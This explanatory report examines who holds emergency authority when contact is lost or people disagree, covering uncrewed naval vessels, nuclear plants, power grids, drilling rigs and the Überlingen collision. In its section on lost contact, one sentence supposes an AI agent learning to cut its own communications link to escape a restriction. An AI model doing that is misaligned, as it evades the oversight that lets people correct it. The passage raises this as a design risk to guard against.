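A safe mode protects a spacecraft only if the spacecraft can keep its power and radio link while it waits. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the Hubble Space Telescope entered safe mode in October 2018 after one of its three active gyroscopes failed, and it was still making observations in 2021, when another fault interrupted them. Encyclopedia.pub also lists the solar observatory SOHO, which entered safe mode in June 1998. Its controllers nearly lost it and needed about four months to restore normal operations.

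### Timeouts, expiring permissions and succession

A spacecraft usually has one ground control to wait for, whereas a machine on a warship may be able to ask several people. A timeout limits how long it waits for each of them. Take the frigate's magazine from the earlier example, with a wall heating up and four minutes left before an explosion. With invented waiting times, the sequence could be:

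1. The controller asks the captain to approve flooding the magazine, and waits 60 seconds.
2. If no answer comes, it asks the damage control officer and waits another 45 seconds.
3. If there is still no answer, it does whatever the captain chose beforehand, which might be to flood the magazine or only to cool the wall.

The two waits use 105 of the 240 seconds, so the flooding has to take effect in the remaining 135. Waiting another 60 seconds for a third person to respond would leave only 75.

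A timeout can also be too short. Suppose breaks in the link last ten seconds on average, and longer ones are exponentially rarer. About 5 per cent of breaks would outlast a 30-second timeout, and about 0.25 per cent would outlast a 60-second one. On a busy, unreliable link, the shorter timeout could cause frequent false emergencies.

An expiring permission is useful when the reasons for it may change. Suppose the crew has just cleared the spaces around the magazine, and the captain gives the controller ten minutes' permission to flood the magazine without asking. The controller starts a clock when the permission arrives and restarts it with each renewal. If ten minutes pass without a renewal, the controller must again ask before flooding.

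When a permission expires, the controller can't tell whether the captain let it lapse because sailors have gone back in, or wanted to renew it but found the line cut. In the second case, the ship could be lost because the permission expired. Expiry therefore suits permissions that depend on where people are, but it makes little sense for permission to close valves around a broken pipe, because the reasons for closing them will be the same in an hour.

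An order of succession determines who may take over from a commander who stops answering. For each post on the list, it has to specify how long the previous commander must be silent, how the machine will recognise the new one, and which powers transfer. If the captain has been silent for the specified time, the next officer claims command with a code. The machine checks the code against its list and announces the change to every station it can reach. If that officer is also silent, the officer in the next post may claim command.

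The leader of a repair party might come last on the list and have authority only over nearby pumps and valves. This is safer than giving full authority to the closest person, who may not know what else a switch controls. On the Bonhomme Richard, somebody cut the power to the ship's only working fire pumps, apparently without realising it.

Succession of command also needs rehearsal. NASA reports that numerous JPL systems failed to switch to their supposedly independent backups, and people who have never practised taking command may also fail to take over.

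### If the controlling ship sinks

The US Navy now has a practical reason to write such a list. Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, said on 14 October 2026 that an uncrewed vessel had deployed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, a first for a carrier strike group. The Navy would not identify the vessel, according to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*. But its manufacturer, Leidos (2026), had said on 8 September that its Seahawk was operating with the group.

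Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) describes Seahawk as a 145-ton trimaran that can operate for months without a crew. It can avoid collisions and restricted areas and follow a set route without GPS, which would keep it afloat and on course for a while after it lost contact. It can also switch to another communications path if the main one fails, but that would not help if the ship at the other end were gone.

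Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this question in November 2026, and the Navy has not published an answer. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reported in June that, according to the Navy's own guidance, the service had no model yet for integrating uncrewed systems into the fleet. In February the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, was still working out the command structure. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expected the deployment to show which command-and-control arrangements the robot ship needs.

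The people with tactical authority may not be able to operate the vessel. *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) reports that during training in April, a sailor from a separate unit, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13, controlled Seahawk with a local remote-control system. If the only trained operators and their equipment are aboard the ship that sinks, another captain could inherit authority over the vessel without being able to control it. A workable succession would need operators and control equipment on at least one other ship, or ashore.

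A vessel that returns to its controlling ship by default would also need an alternative, since it might go to where that ship had just sunk. It could help any survivors there. Cao said the Navy had used another uncrewed vessel that summer to rescue the crew of a downed helicopter. But if the enemy was still there, the Navy could lose the returning vessel.

*Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) reports that a centre established on 24 September will test uncrewed systems without reliable communications, develop tactics and train sailors. In August, *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) described an analysis that favours relying more on uncrewed systems alone. The test results may matter more if the Navy follows that analysis.

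### Two ships with one uncrewed vessel

A list of successors can create a new problem, because the crew of the next ship in line can't tell from silence whether the commanding ship has sunk or only lost an antenna. Suppose a destroyer controls an uncrewed vessel and a frigate is next in line. The destroyer sends the frigate a message every minute, and the frigate replies. If the frigate hears nothing for five minutes after its last reply, it takes command.

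In this invented timeline, the radio link between the two ships fails just after a reply at 12:00, but both can still contact the vessel. The right-hand column adds two rules. The destroyer's command expires four minutes after it sent the last message that the frigate answered, and every order carries a number that goes up by one when command changes hands.

| Time | Succession only | Succession with expiry and numbered command |
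|---|---|---|
| 12:04 | The destroyer keeps the vessel on patrol | The destroyer's command expires, so it stops giving orders. The vessel continues its patrol |
| 12:05 | The frigate assumes the destroyer has sunk and sends the vessel to look for survivors | The frigate does the same, and its orders carry the number 2 |
| 12:06 | The destroyer sees the vessel leave and orders it back | A delayed order from the destroyer arrives. The vessel ignores it because it carries the number 1 |
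| 12:07 | The frigate repeats its order, and the vessel turns round again | The vessel continues its search |
| 12:20 | The link returns, and both captains believe they are in command | The link returns. The frigate stays in command until it hands over, and the destroyer's new orders carry the number 3 |

The destroyer has to stop a minute before the frigate may start, in case their clocks disagree slightly. Computer engineers use the same technique, called a lease, to keep two machines from changing the same data.

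When the link returns, neither crew should change anything until they have compared the orders they gave. Orders given before the break but not yet carried out should expire, for the same reason JPL's spacecraft do not restart abandoned work.

These rules leave the vessel without a commander for a minute. They would also work badly if the frigate had sunk, because the destroyer would lose command and nobody would replace it. A third ship would help. A captain would then need the support of one of the other two ships to hold command, and no ship could support two captains at once, so at most one captain could be in command. If jamming separated all three ships, no captain could command the vessel, and it would have to rely on its default.

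### Should silence narrow or widen a machine's authority?

US weapons policy has favoured narrowing a machine's authority when it loses contact. In 2012, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days.

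The argument for narrowing a machine's authority when it loses contact is that it loses information as well as supervision. Nobody can tell it that a target is friendly or that the battle has ended. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had this problem, and a machine in their position might have had even less information.

The argument for giving a machine wider authority when it loses contact is that a machine that always needs permission is useless when it can't get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where an enemy has degraded or blocked communications. Officers who lose contact may act on their commander's intent, and some drilling rigs have equipment that automatically seals the well when it loses contact with the rig.

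The two sides often have different actions in mind. Sealing a well or closing a valve is protective, and a mistake usually wastes only money or time. Choosing a person or a ship to attack is irreversible. The difficult cases are both protective and irreversible, such as firing at what seems to be an incoming missile. For missile defense, a commander can set narrow criteria for automatic fire before the battle and keep them the same whether or not the link works, so that the machine can defend the ship without gaining any authority when it loses contact.

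Keeping the criteria for firing the same after contact is lost also avoids giving an adversary a reason to jam the link. If losing contact widened a vessel's authority to fire, an enemy could widen it by jamming, and might then try to trick the vessel into attacking a neutral ship. Similarly, an AI agent trained to finish its tasks might learn to cut contact itself if doing so removed a restriction.

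Enemies still have a reason to jam a machine whose authority narrows when it loses contact, because they can disable one that stops whenever its link fails. The Aerospace Corporation warns that attackers who understand how a satellite responds to faults could use that response to make it vulnerable, for example by forcing it into a safe mode that bypasses encryption. But an enemy who can halt a vessel usually does less harm than one who can make it fire, so narrowing authority is still the better rule for weapons.

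For protective actions, a designer can make jamming less useful by requiring evidence of the hazard, as well as lost contact, before the machine acts alone. A controller might close the valves around a broken fire main without approval only if the link is down and two separate sensors detect a loss of pressure. An enemy would then have to jam the link and fake both readings to trigger the action, and would succeed only in closing a few of the ship's valves.

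## How do nuclear plants, power grids and drilling rigs assign emergency authority?

In all three industries, somebody close to the hazard may act without asking a distant superior, and a machine may act when nobody is quick enough. Most of the accidents that tested these arrangements went wrong for reasons other than who held authority. At Three Mile Island, operators had the authority to stop the emergency cooling and used it because their instruments misled them. In Ohio in 2003, the people entitled to cut off customers didn't realise in time that they needed to. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon acted too late, and their automatic backup could not seal the well. Fukushima is the clearest case of distant superiors trying to stop the right action, and the plant's manager disobeyed them.

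### Nuclear plants: fast shutdown, slow cooling

A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as a strong earthquake or a loss of cooling water. Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Nobody has to approve the shutdown, and an operator can also trigger it by hand. This is an easy case under the reversibility test, because a needless shutdown does little harm beyond some lost output. All the reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi and Daini plants shut down automatically in the earthquake of 11 March 2011, according to their owner, TEPCO.

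A reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power and several hours later with about 1 per cent, so cooling has to continue for days. Emergency cooling starts automatically, but people then have to manage it, and they may need to do something their licence forbids.

A US nuclear plant's licence and technical specifications set limits such as how long a safety pump may be out of service. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear rules lets the plant depart from them in an emergency if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people as well is immediately apparent. Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator, who holds a federal licence to direct the people at the controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory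 Commission (NRC) notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* confirms that this is the lowest rank that may approve a departure. The plant must tell the NRC within an hour but does not need its agreement first.

Less urgent problems go to the higher tier. For example, if obeying the licence would force a pointless shutdown, the plant can ask the NRC to temporarily stop enforcing a condition, under the procedure in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a parallel rule for newer reactors keeps the same emergency test but also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" give approval in some cases.

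Section 50.54(x) is broader than most pre-authorizations. It specifies the circumstances and the rank of the person who decides, but not the actions, which makes it closer to mission command than to a preset valve. The rule sets a minimum rank for approving a departure, but does not specify what the senior operator should do if someone more senior forbids it.

### The override at Three Mile Island

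At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within ten seconds. The valve should then have closed but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control-room light went out when the valve received its signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

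About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. Within another three minutes, the operators had shut one pump down and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They could see the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, where steam was replacing water and pushing up the level in the tank. About half the core melted, though little radioactive material escaped from the plant. John Kemeny's presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on.

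Operators sometimes need to stop emergency cooling. The pumps can start when there is no leak, and then they may overfill the system and force water out through the relief valves. A sudden flow of cold water can also strain a hot reactor vessel. US plants therefore kept the override. To keep operators from relying on one gauge, plant procedures now list several readings that must agree before operators stop the pumps, including one showing that the cooling water is well below its boiling point.

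Fukushima's Unit 1 shows how a reasonable override can become dangerous. Its isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pumps, started automatically a few minutes after the earthquake. The operators stopped it about eleven minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than its limit of 55 °C an hour, and then ran it on and off. They had just closed a valve when the tsunami cut the power. The control panel went dark, and plant managers believed for hours that the condenser was working.

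### The order to stop the seawater

The government in Tokyo had formal powers over the emergency but very little information. At about 4:45 p.m. on 11 March, TEPCO reported that it might be unable to get water into two reactors, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter from the Japanese government inquiry's final report. The nuclear regulator checked the report and took it to the industry minister, who then took it to Prime Minister Naoto Kan. Kan asked technical and legal questions that officials could not answer, and left for a meeting of party leaders. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03 p.m., more than two hours after TEPCO's report.

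Kan and several ministers then began discussing what the plant should do, including how to vent the reactors and which water to pump into them. At first they worked in a basement with no mobile phone signal. TEPCO had expected to deal with the regulator and had not planned for liaison staff at the Prime Minister's Office. As a result, the executives it had sent to explain the situation ended up passing advice to the plant by telephone.

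Fresh water was running short at Unit 1 by noon on 12 March. TEPCO records that the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to pump in seawater, and that the company's president approved. An explosion at 3:36 p.m. damaged the hoses. According to TEPCO's timeline, headquarters and the plant heard at about 6:05 p.m. that the industry minister had ordered the injection, which began at 7:04. At 7:25, the company's liaison at the Prime Minister's Office told them that the office had not yet approved it.

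TEPCO's headquarters told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater. He quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to carry on whatever he heard next, then gave the order to stop over the video link so that headquarters would hear it, and the pumping continued. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* explains that one worry was that salt would make the reactors unusable, but that the damage to the cores had already made this irrelevant. Officials in Tokyo had also asked whether seawater might restart the chain reaction.

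Most of Unit 1's fuel had probably melted before the seawater arrived, so Yoshida's disobedience could not have saved the core. But stopping the seawater would have removed the only cooling available, and nobody at headquarters had a better way to cool the reactor. The instruction to stop also contradicted one that a minister had already given.

The inquiry found that Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion as the Prime Minister's Office before its advice arrived, so the advice made little difference. On the several occasions when they disagreed, TEPCO and Yoshida gave the office's view priority, including on the seawater for Unit 1, the plan for lowering the pressure in Unit 2 and the use of fresh water in Unit 3. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* thus describes a distant office that had the most influence when it disagreed with Yoshida, who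 knew the plant best.

Yoshida's trick protected the reactor but gave headquarters false information, which could have been dangerous if anyone there had used it to plan the next step. TEPCO later reprimanded him verbally. An explicit rule that only the superintendent could stop the water would have let him refuse openly.

### Power grids: cutting off some customers to save the rest

An electricity grid has to produce as much power as its customers use at every moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. If the frequency drops too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

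Automatic load shedding interrupts this process. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls below preset levels, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. They don't need a message from a control room, so they work even when communications have failed. Engineers choose the levels and the customers long beforehand, and nobody has time to veto a disconnection as it happens.

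Control room operators can also shed load by hand, for instance to relieve an overheating power line while the frequency is still normal. North American reliability standards give them the authority to do this without asking their managers or the customers. These standards were voluntary in 2003. The Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that making them compulsory was the leading recommendation after that year's blackout.

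### Ohio, 2003: nobody used the authority

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with failures on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. From 3:05 p.m., high-voltage lines switched off one after another when they touched overgrown trees, and each loss put more current on the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed without the operators noticing. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that the operators did not believe other companies' reports of failed lines until 3:42. At about 3:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The operators never declared an emergency or tried to shed load.

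Another important line, Sammis–Star, disconnected at 4:05:57. Seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units had stopped and tens of millions of people had no electricity. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line disconnected could have averted the wider blackout.

The supervisor's call left about twenty minutes for a decision, but FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely and would have had to send people to the switches for the rest. Its yearly plan for reducing load was designed for power shortages, when a utility can rotate the cuts among groups of customers. Separate procedures for overloads and low voltage included instructions to disconnect customers, but the operators did not follow them. The amount of load FirstEnergy needed to shed also grew as more lines failed. An operator who understood the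 danger at 3:45 might therefore have had the authority and the will to shed 1,500 megawatts and still have run out of time.

Operators at the neighbouring utility AEP had spotted potential overloads earlier, at 3:36, and called PJM, which coordinated their part of the grid, but the two found no practical remedy across company boundaries. FirstEnergy's coordinator, MISO, had a limited view of the utility's network and lacked clear authority to act. The Task Force put much of the blame on poor awareness inside FirstEnergy, where operators kept separate handwritten logs and one responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the others.

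Automatic equipment both worsened and limited the failure. The Sammis–Star line disconnected because its relay responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. Similar relays then disconnected lines across several states, which left people less time to try to contain the failure. But automatic load shedding helped keep the power on in most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces after they separated from the failing area.

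FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that could respond to the problem. The Task Force considered it too late for FirstEnergy's operators to prevent the blackout by shedding load once the Sammis–Star line had failed. But its modelling suggested that relays responding to low voltage might still have shed enough load about three minutes later to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the failure.

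### Spain and Portugal, 2025: no time to use it

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed too fast for anybody to follow. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the sequence began at 12:32:57 with the loss of 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 more across several provinces almost immediately after that. By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, their alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

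The generators had disconnected because the voltage was too high. Each had been helping to hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but affects voltage. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the generators still connected.

Load-shedding relays in both countries had authority to act and did so promptly, as designed. But they were designed to correct falling frequency, not high voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, notes that the shedding made the voltage problem worse.

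Operators had a suitable tool in shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had to switch these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and could not connect those that were off in time.

The important human decisions came before the final minute. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. In the investigators' simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The investigators recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and redesigning the defence plans for rapid voltage changes.

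Several generators also disconnected before the voltage reached the limits in the rules, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Setting a relay cautiously reduces the risk to one solar farm but shifts it to the whole grid. Experts from unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the investigation panel, which gave it reason to be frank about this, though ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that the Spanish and Portuguese operators also had members on it.

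Load shedding can fail even when the problem is falling frequency. In July 2025, a broken wire put a Czech power line out of service, and an unexpected drop in generation a couple of minutes later overloaded others. Part of the country became cut off with far more demand than supply. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area's grid collapsed immediately.

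### Drilling rigs: cut the pipe and leave

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. A pipe called the riser connected it to a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. For the worst emergencies, the preventer had a blind shear ram, a valve with two blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Pressing the emergency disconnect button should close this ram and then release the riser, so the rig can move away from the oil and gas feeding a fire.

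The blowout preventer also had a "deadman" system for cases when nobody could press a button. It was supposed to close the ram automatically if the preventer lost electrical power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Requiring all three to fail guards against cutting the pipe because of one broken cable.

On the Deepwater Horizon, several people could order the rig disconnected from the well. In testimony reproduced on the website Awesome Stories, installation manager Jimmy Harrell named the driller, the toolpusher (who supervises the drilling crew) and himself, and at times the captain "during a real emergency". Harrell was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and Captain Curt Kuchta took over when it was under way or in an emergency. Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* describes how Coast Guard investigators examined the effect of this double command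 on the crew's decisions.

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon crew noticed odd pressure readings, stopped the pumps at 9:30 p.m. and spent about ten minutes trying to explain the readings. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, from the presidential commission on the spill, concludes that gas was entering the well during this time and that closing the blowout preventer promptly would have kept the gas below the riser. The officer in the Bonhomme Richard fire similarly wanted "eyes on" the fire before announcing it.

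Drilling mud burst onto the rig between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew tried to close the well with gentler valves, as their handbook advised. The handbook reserved the blind shear ram for "exceptional circumstances", and investigators found no evidence that anyone tried it before the first explosion at about 9:49.

The crew also sent the mud and gas through a separator on the rig instead of over the side. Somebody seems to have set the valves that way beforehand, possibly to avoid violating pollution rules by spilling oil-based mud into the sea. The separator was too small for such a flow, and gas spread across the deck. Sending the flow overboard might not have prevented the explosion, but it would probably have given the crew more time. The handbook recommended the overboard line for severe flows but listed it ninth in its steps for handling gas in the riser.

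### Seven minutes on the bridge

After the explosion, Chris Pleasant, the supervisor responsible for the blowout preventer, ran to the bridge and told Captain Kuchta that he was disconnecting. Kuchta replied, "Calm down, we're not EDSing," referring to the emergency disconnect system. Harrell and BP's representative Don Vidrine backed Pleasant, who pressed the button at about 9:56. The panel lit up, but the rig stayed attached.

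A court later held the captain responsible for failing to disconnect in time and found that he had been confused about who was in charge, according to *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, a summary by the law firm Morrow & Sheppard. But the seven minutes after the explosion may have made no difference, because the Chief Counsel's team believed that the explosion had already cut the cables that carried the command to the seabed.

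Acting between 9:43 and 9:49 might not have saved everyone. By the time the crew tried to close the well, gas had passed the blowout preventer. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* concludes that the rig would have exploded and eleven men would have died even if the preventer had worked perfectly. *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (2011), a post on the offshore safety blog Bud's Offshore Energy, argues that the men would probably have been safe if the rig had disconnected before the first surge. Both judgements suggest that the best chance to save them came while the crew were still investigating the odd readings, and that the person who needed to act was on the drill floor.

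### Why the backup did not seal the well

Investigators disagree about when the blind shear ram closed. The explosion probably triggered the deadman, which closed the ram, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016). BP thought the ram closed on 22 April, when an underwater robot cut a rod designed to trigger the ram if the rig drifted away. Either way, the ram failed to seal the well. Later examination showed that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades, so they could not cut it cleanly.

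The deadman was in poor condition. It needed at least one of its two control units to work. Tests after the accident found that a 27-volt battery in one unit supplied less than 8 volts and that the other unit had a faulty valve. Transocean disputed that the battery was flat on the night of the accident. Its own records suggest that the crew had not replaced the batteries in one unit for two and a half years, although the manufacturer recommended replacing them every year. The Chief Counsel's team also found no sign that anyone had tested the deadman before lowering the equipment to the seabed.

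Even a working shear ram cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe. A 2001 study for the US regulator recommended fitting two shear rams so that a joint could block only one, but the Deepwater Horizon had just one. In another study, only three of six rams cut the pipe under working conditions.

Poor records also hampered the response. For two days, crews used a robot to pump fluid into a port because they thought this would close a ram around the pipe. An earlier modification had left the port connected to a ram used for tests, which could not stop the flow.

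### Speed, reversibility and blame

| | Nuclear plant | Power grid | Drilling rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act in these accidents | Seconds for shutdown, minutes to hours for cooling | About 20 minutes in Ohio after the supervisor's call, and 22 seconds in Iberia between the first large loss and loss of step | About 10 minutes between the odd readings and mud on the rig |
| Can people undo an early action? | Shutdown yes, seawater no | Yes, usually within hours | The rig can return, but the crew must repair the damage and recover the well |
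| Who or what may act alone? | The shutdown system, or a senior operator who must depart from the licence | Frequency relays, or the control-room operator | The deadman if all links fail, or the driller or toolpusher |
| Protection for acting early | The departure is lawful if it meets the rule's conditions | Investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended legal protection | US rules now protect people who stop dangerous work |

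The case for letting the lowest tier act early is strongest for load shedding, because electricity can be restored the same day. In the Ohio case, the blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts. If shedding 1,500 megawatts would certainly have prevented it, and each megawatt lost did equal harm, shedding was worthwhile whenever the chance of a blackout was above 1,500 ÷ 61,800, or about 2.4 per cent.

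An operator who followed that rule exactly at the threshold would cut people off needlessly about forty times for every blackout prevented. The public would notice the needless cuts but not the prevented blackout. This is a good reason to protect operators, and the Task Force recommended shielding those who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. Such protection would not have been enough in 2003, when FirstEnergy's operators failed to act mainly because they did not understand what was happening.

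Early action is harder to justify when it destroys something valuable. Pumping seawater into a reactor ruins it permanently, and shearing a drill pipe can set an oil company back by weeks. People at the controls will expect to answer for that loss, so they have reason to look for more evidence while the time to act runs out. The US nuclear rule handles this better than the rig's handbook did because it specifies the emergency in which a drastic step is lawful and the rank that may approve it.

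Since 2013, US offshore regulations have required companies to make clear who has final authority on a rig and to let any worker stop a dangerous task without fear of reprisal. The rule on final authority addresses the confusion on the Deepwater Horizon's bridge. The right to stop work is less help to a driller deciding whether to disconnect, because it does not clearly cover a drastic new action like cutting the pipe and abandoning the well.

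## Whose instruction should prevail when an automatic system and a person disagree?

The automatic system's instruction should prevail when several people have to act together within seconds and cannot check with each other first. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew obeyed an automatic instruction and the other obeyed an air traffic controller. A person should be able to overrule the system when they know something its sensors have missed and can act without disrupting what others are doing.

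### How the system coordinates two aircraft

On the Deepwater Horizon's bridge, the people who disagreed about disconnecting could at least hear each other. The crews of two aircraft on a collision course rarely have time to talk, and if both dive they may still hit each other. Airliners therefore carry TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which chooses opposite manoeuvres for them. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, investigated the 2002 collision, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes how the system works:

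1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and TCAS works out their distance and direction from the replies.
2. Every second, it recalculates how close each aircraft will come, and when.
3. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest point.
4. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems exchange data, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
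5. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the aircraft move, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

The pilots normally have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. In 2002, controllers did not receive the advisories automatically, so they learned of one only if a pilot reported it.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard were both flying at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. Their courses crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

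| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend". The pilot starts to do so about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb", just as the pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | | The copilot says that TCAS says "climb". The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
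| 30 | | The pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting faster |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order and reports traffic on the right, though it is on the left |
| 27 | | The pilot pushes forward again |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The descent continues |
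| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, twice pointed out the advisory to climb, and the navigator said the other aircraft would pass beneath them. But the controller had directly ordered the captain to descend, and then repeated the order.

The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. The controller's order would probably also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision. The table below shows the four combinations. The first row is a rough estimate based on the Tupolev's actual descent and the climb rate in a TCAS advisory.

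| | Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing stays level | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below | Tupolev passes perhaps 700 feet above |
| Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Collision | Safe separation |

The Tupolev's captain could therefore have been right that the controller's order was a workable way to avoid the Boeing and still have collided with it. He most needed to know which instruction the other crew would follow.

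### One controller and no telephone

The controller gave the order late, partly because of how the Zurich centre ran its night shifts. Two controllers were on duty, but managers had for years tolerated one resting while the other worked, and one had gone to rest about twenty minutes before the collision. The other was doing several jobs, moving between two workstations. At the second, he was guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen on a different radio frequency. Neither controller had known about the Airbus when the first went to rest.

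Technicians were also changing the centre's computer systems that night. Their work removed the visual collision warning from the controller's radar screen and cut off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone system, which had a fault. The BFU found that a computer had issued an audible collision warning 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it.

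Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received their own automatic warning more than two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but could not get through. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach, before acting outside their own area. The main telephone lines became usable again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer the four calls that came in after that.

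The investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had published ambiguous rules, which national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The Tupolev crew therefore did not simply ignore a clear order of precedence.

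### A rule that needs everyone to follow it

Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to the Swiss aviation office's *Resolution advisories* (FOCA, 2025). *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that pilots trained in the United States already gave TCAS priority and that ICAO now agrees.

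A rule that controllers always prevail might also have prevented the Überlingen collision, if the Boeing's crew had waited for an order. But TCAS is better suited to the last half-minute. It recalculates every second, while the controller's screen that night refreshed every twelve seconds. It can instruct both crews at once, whereas the controller needed nearly eight seconds to give one order to one crew. It also works when a control centre's telephones are down.

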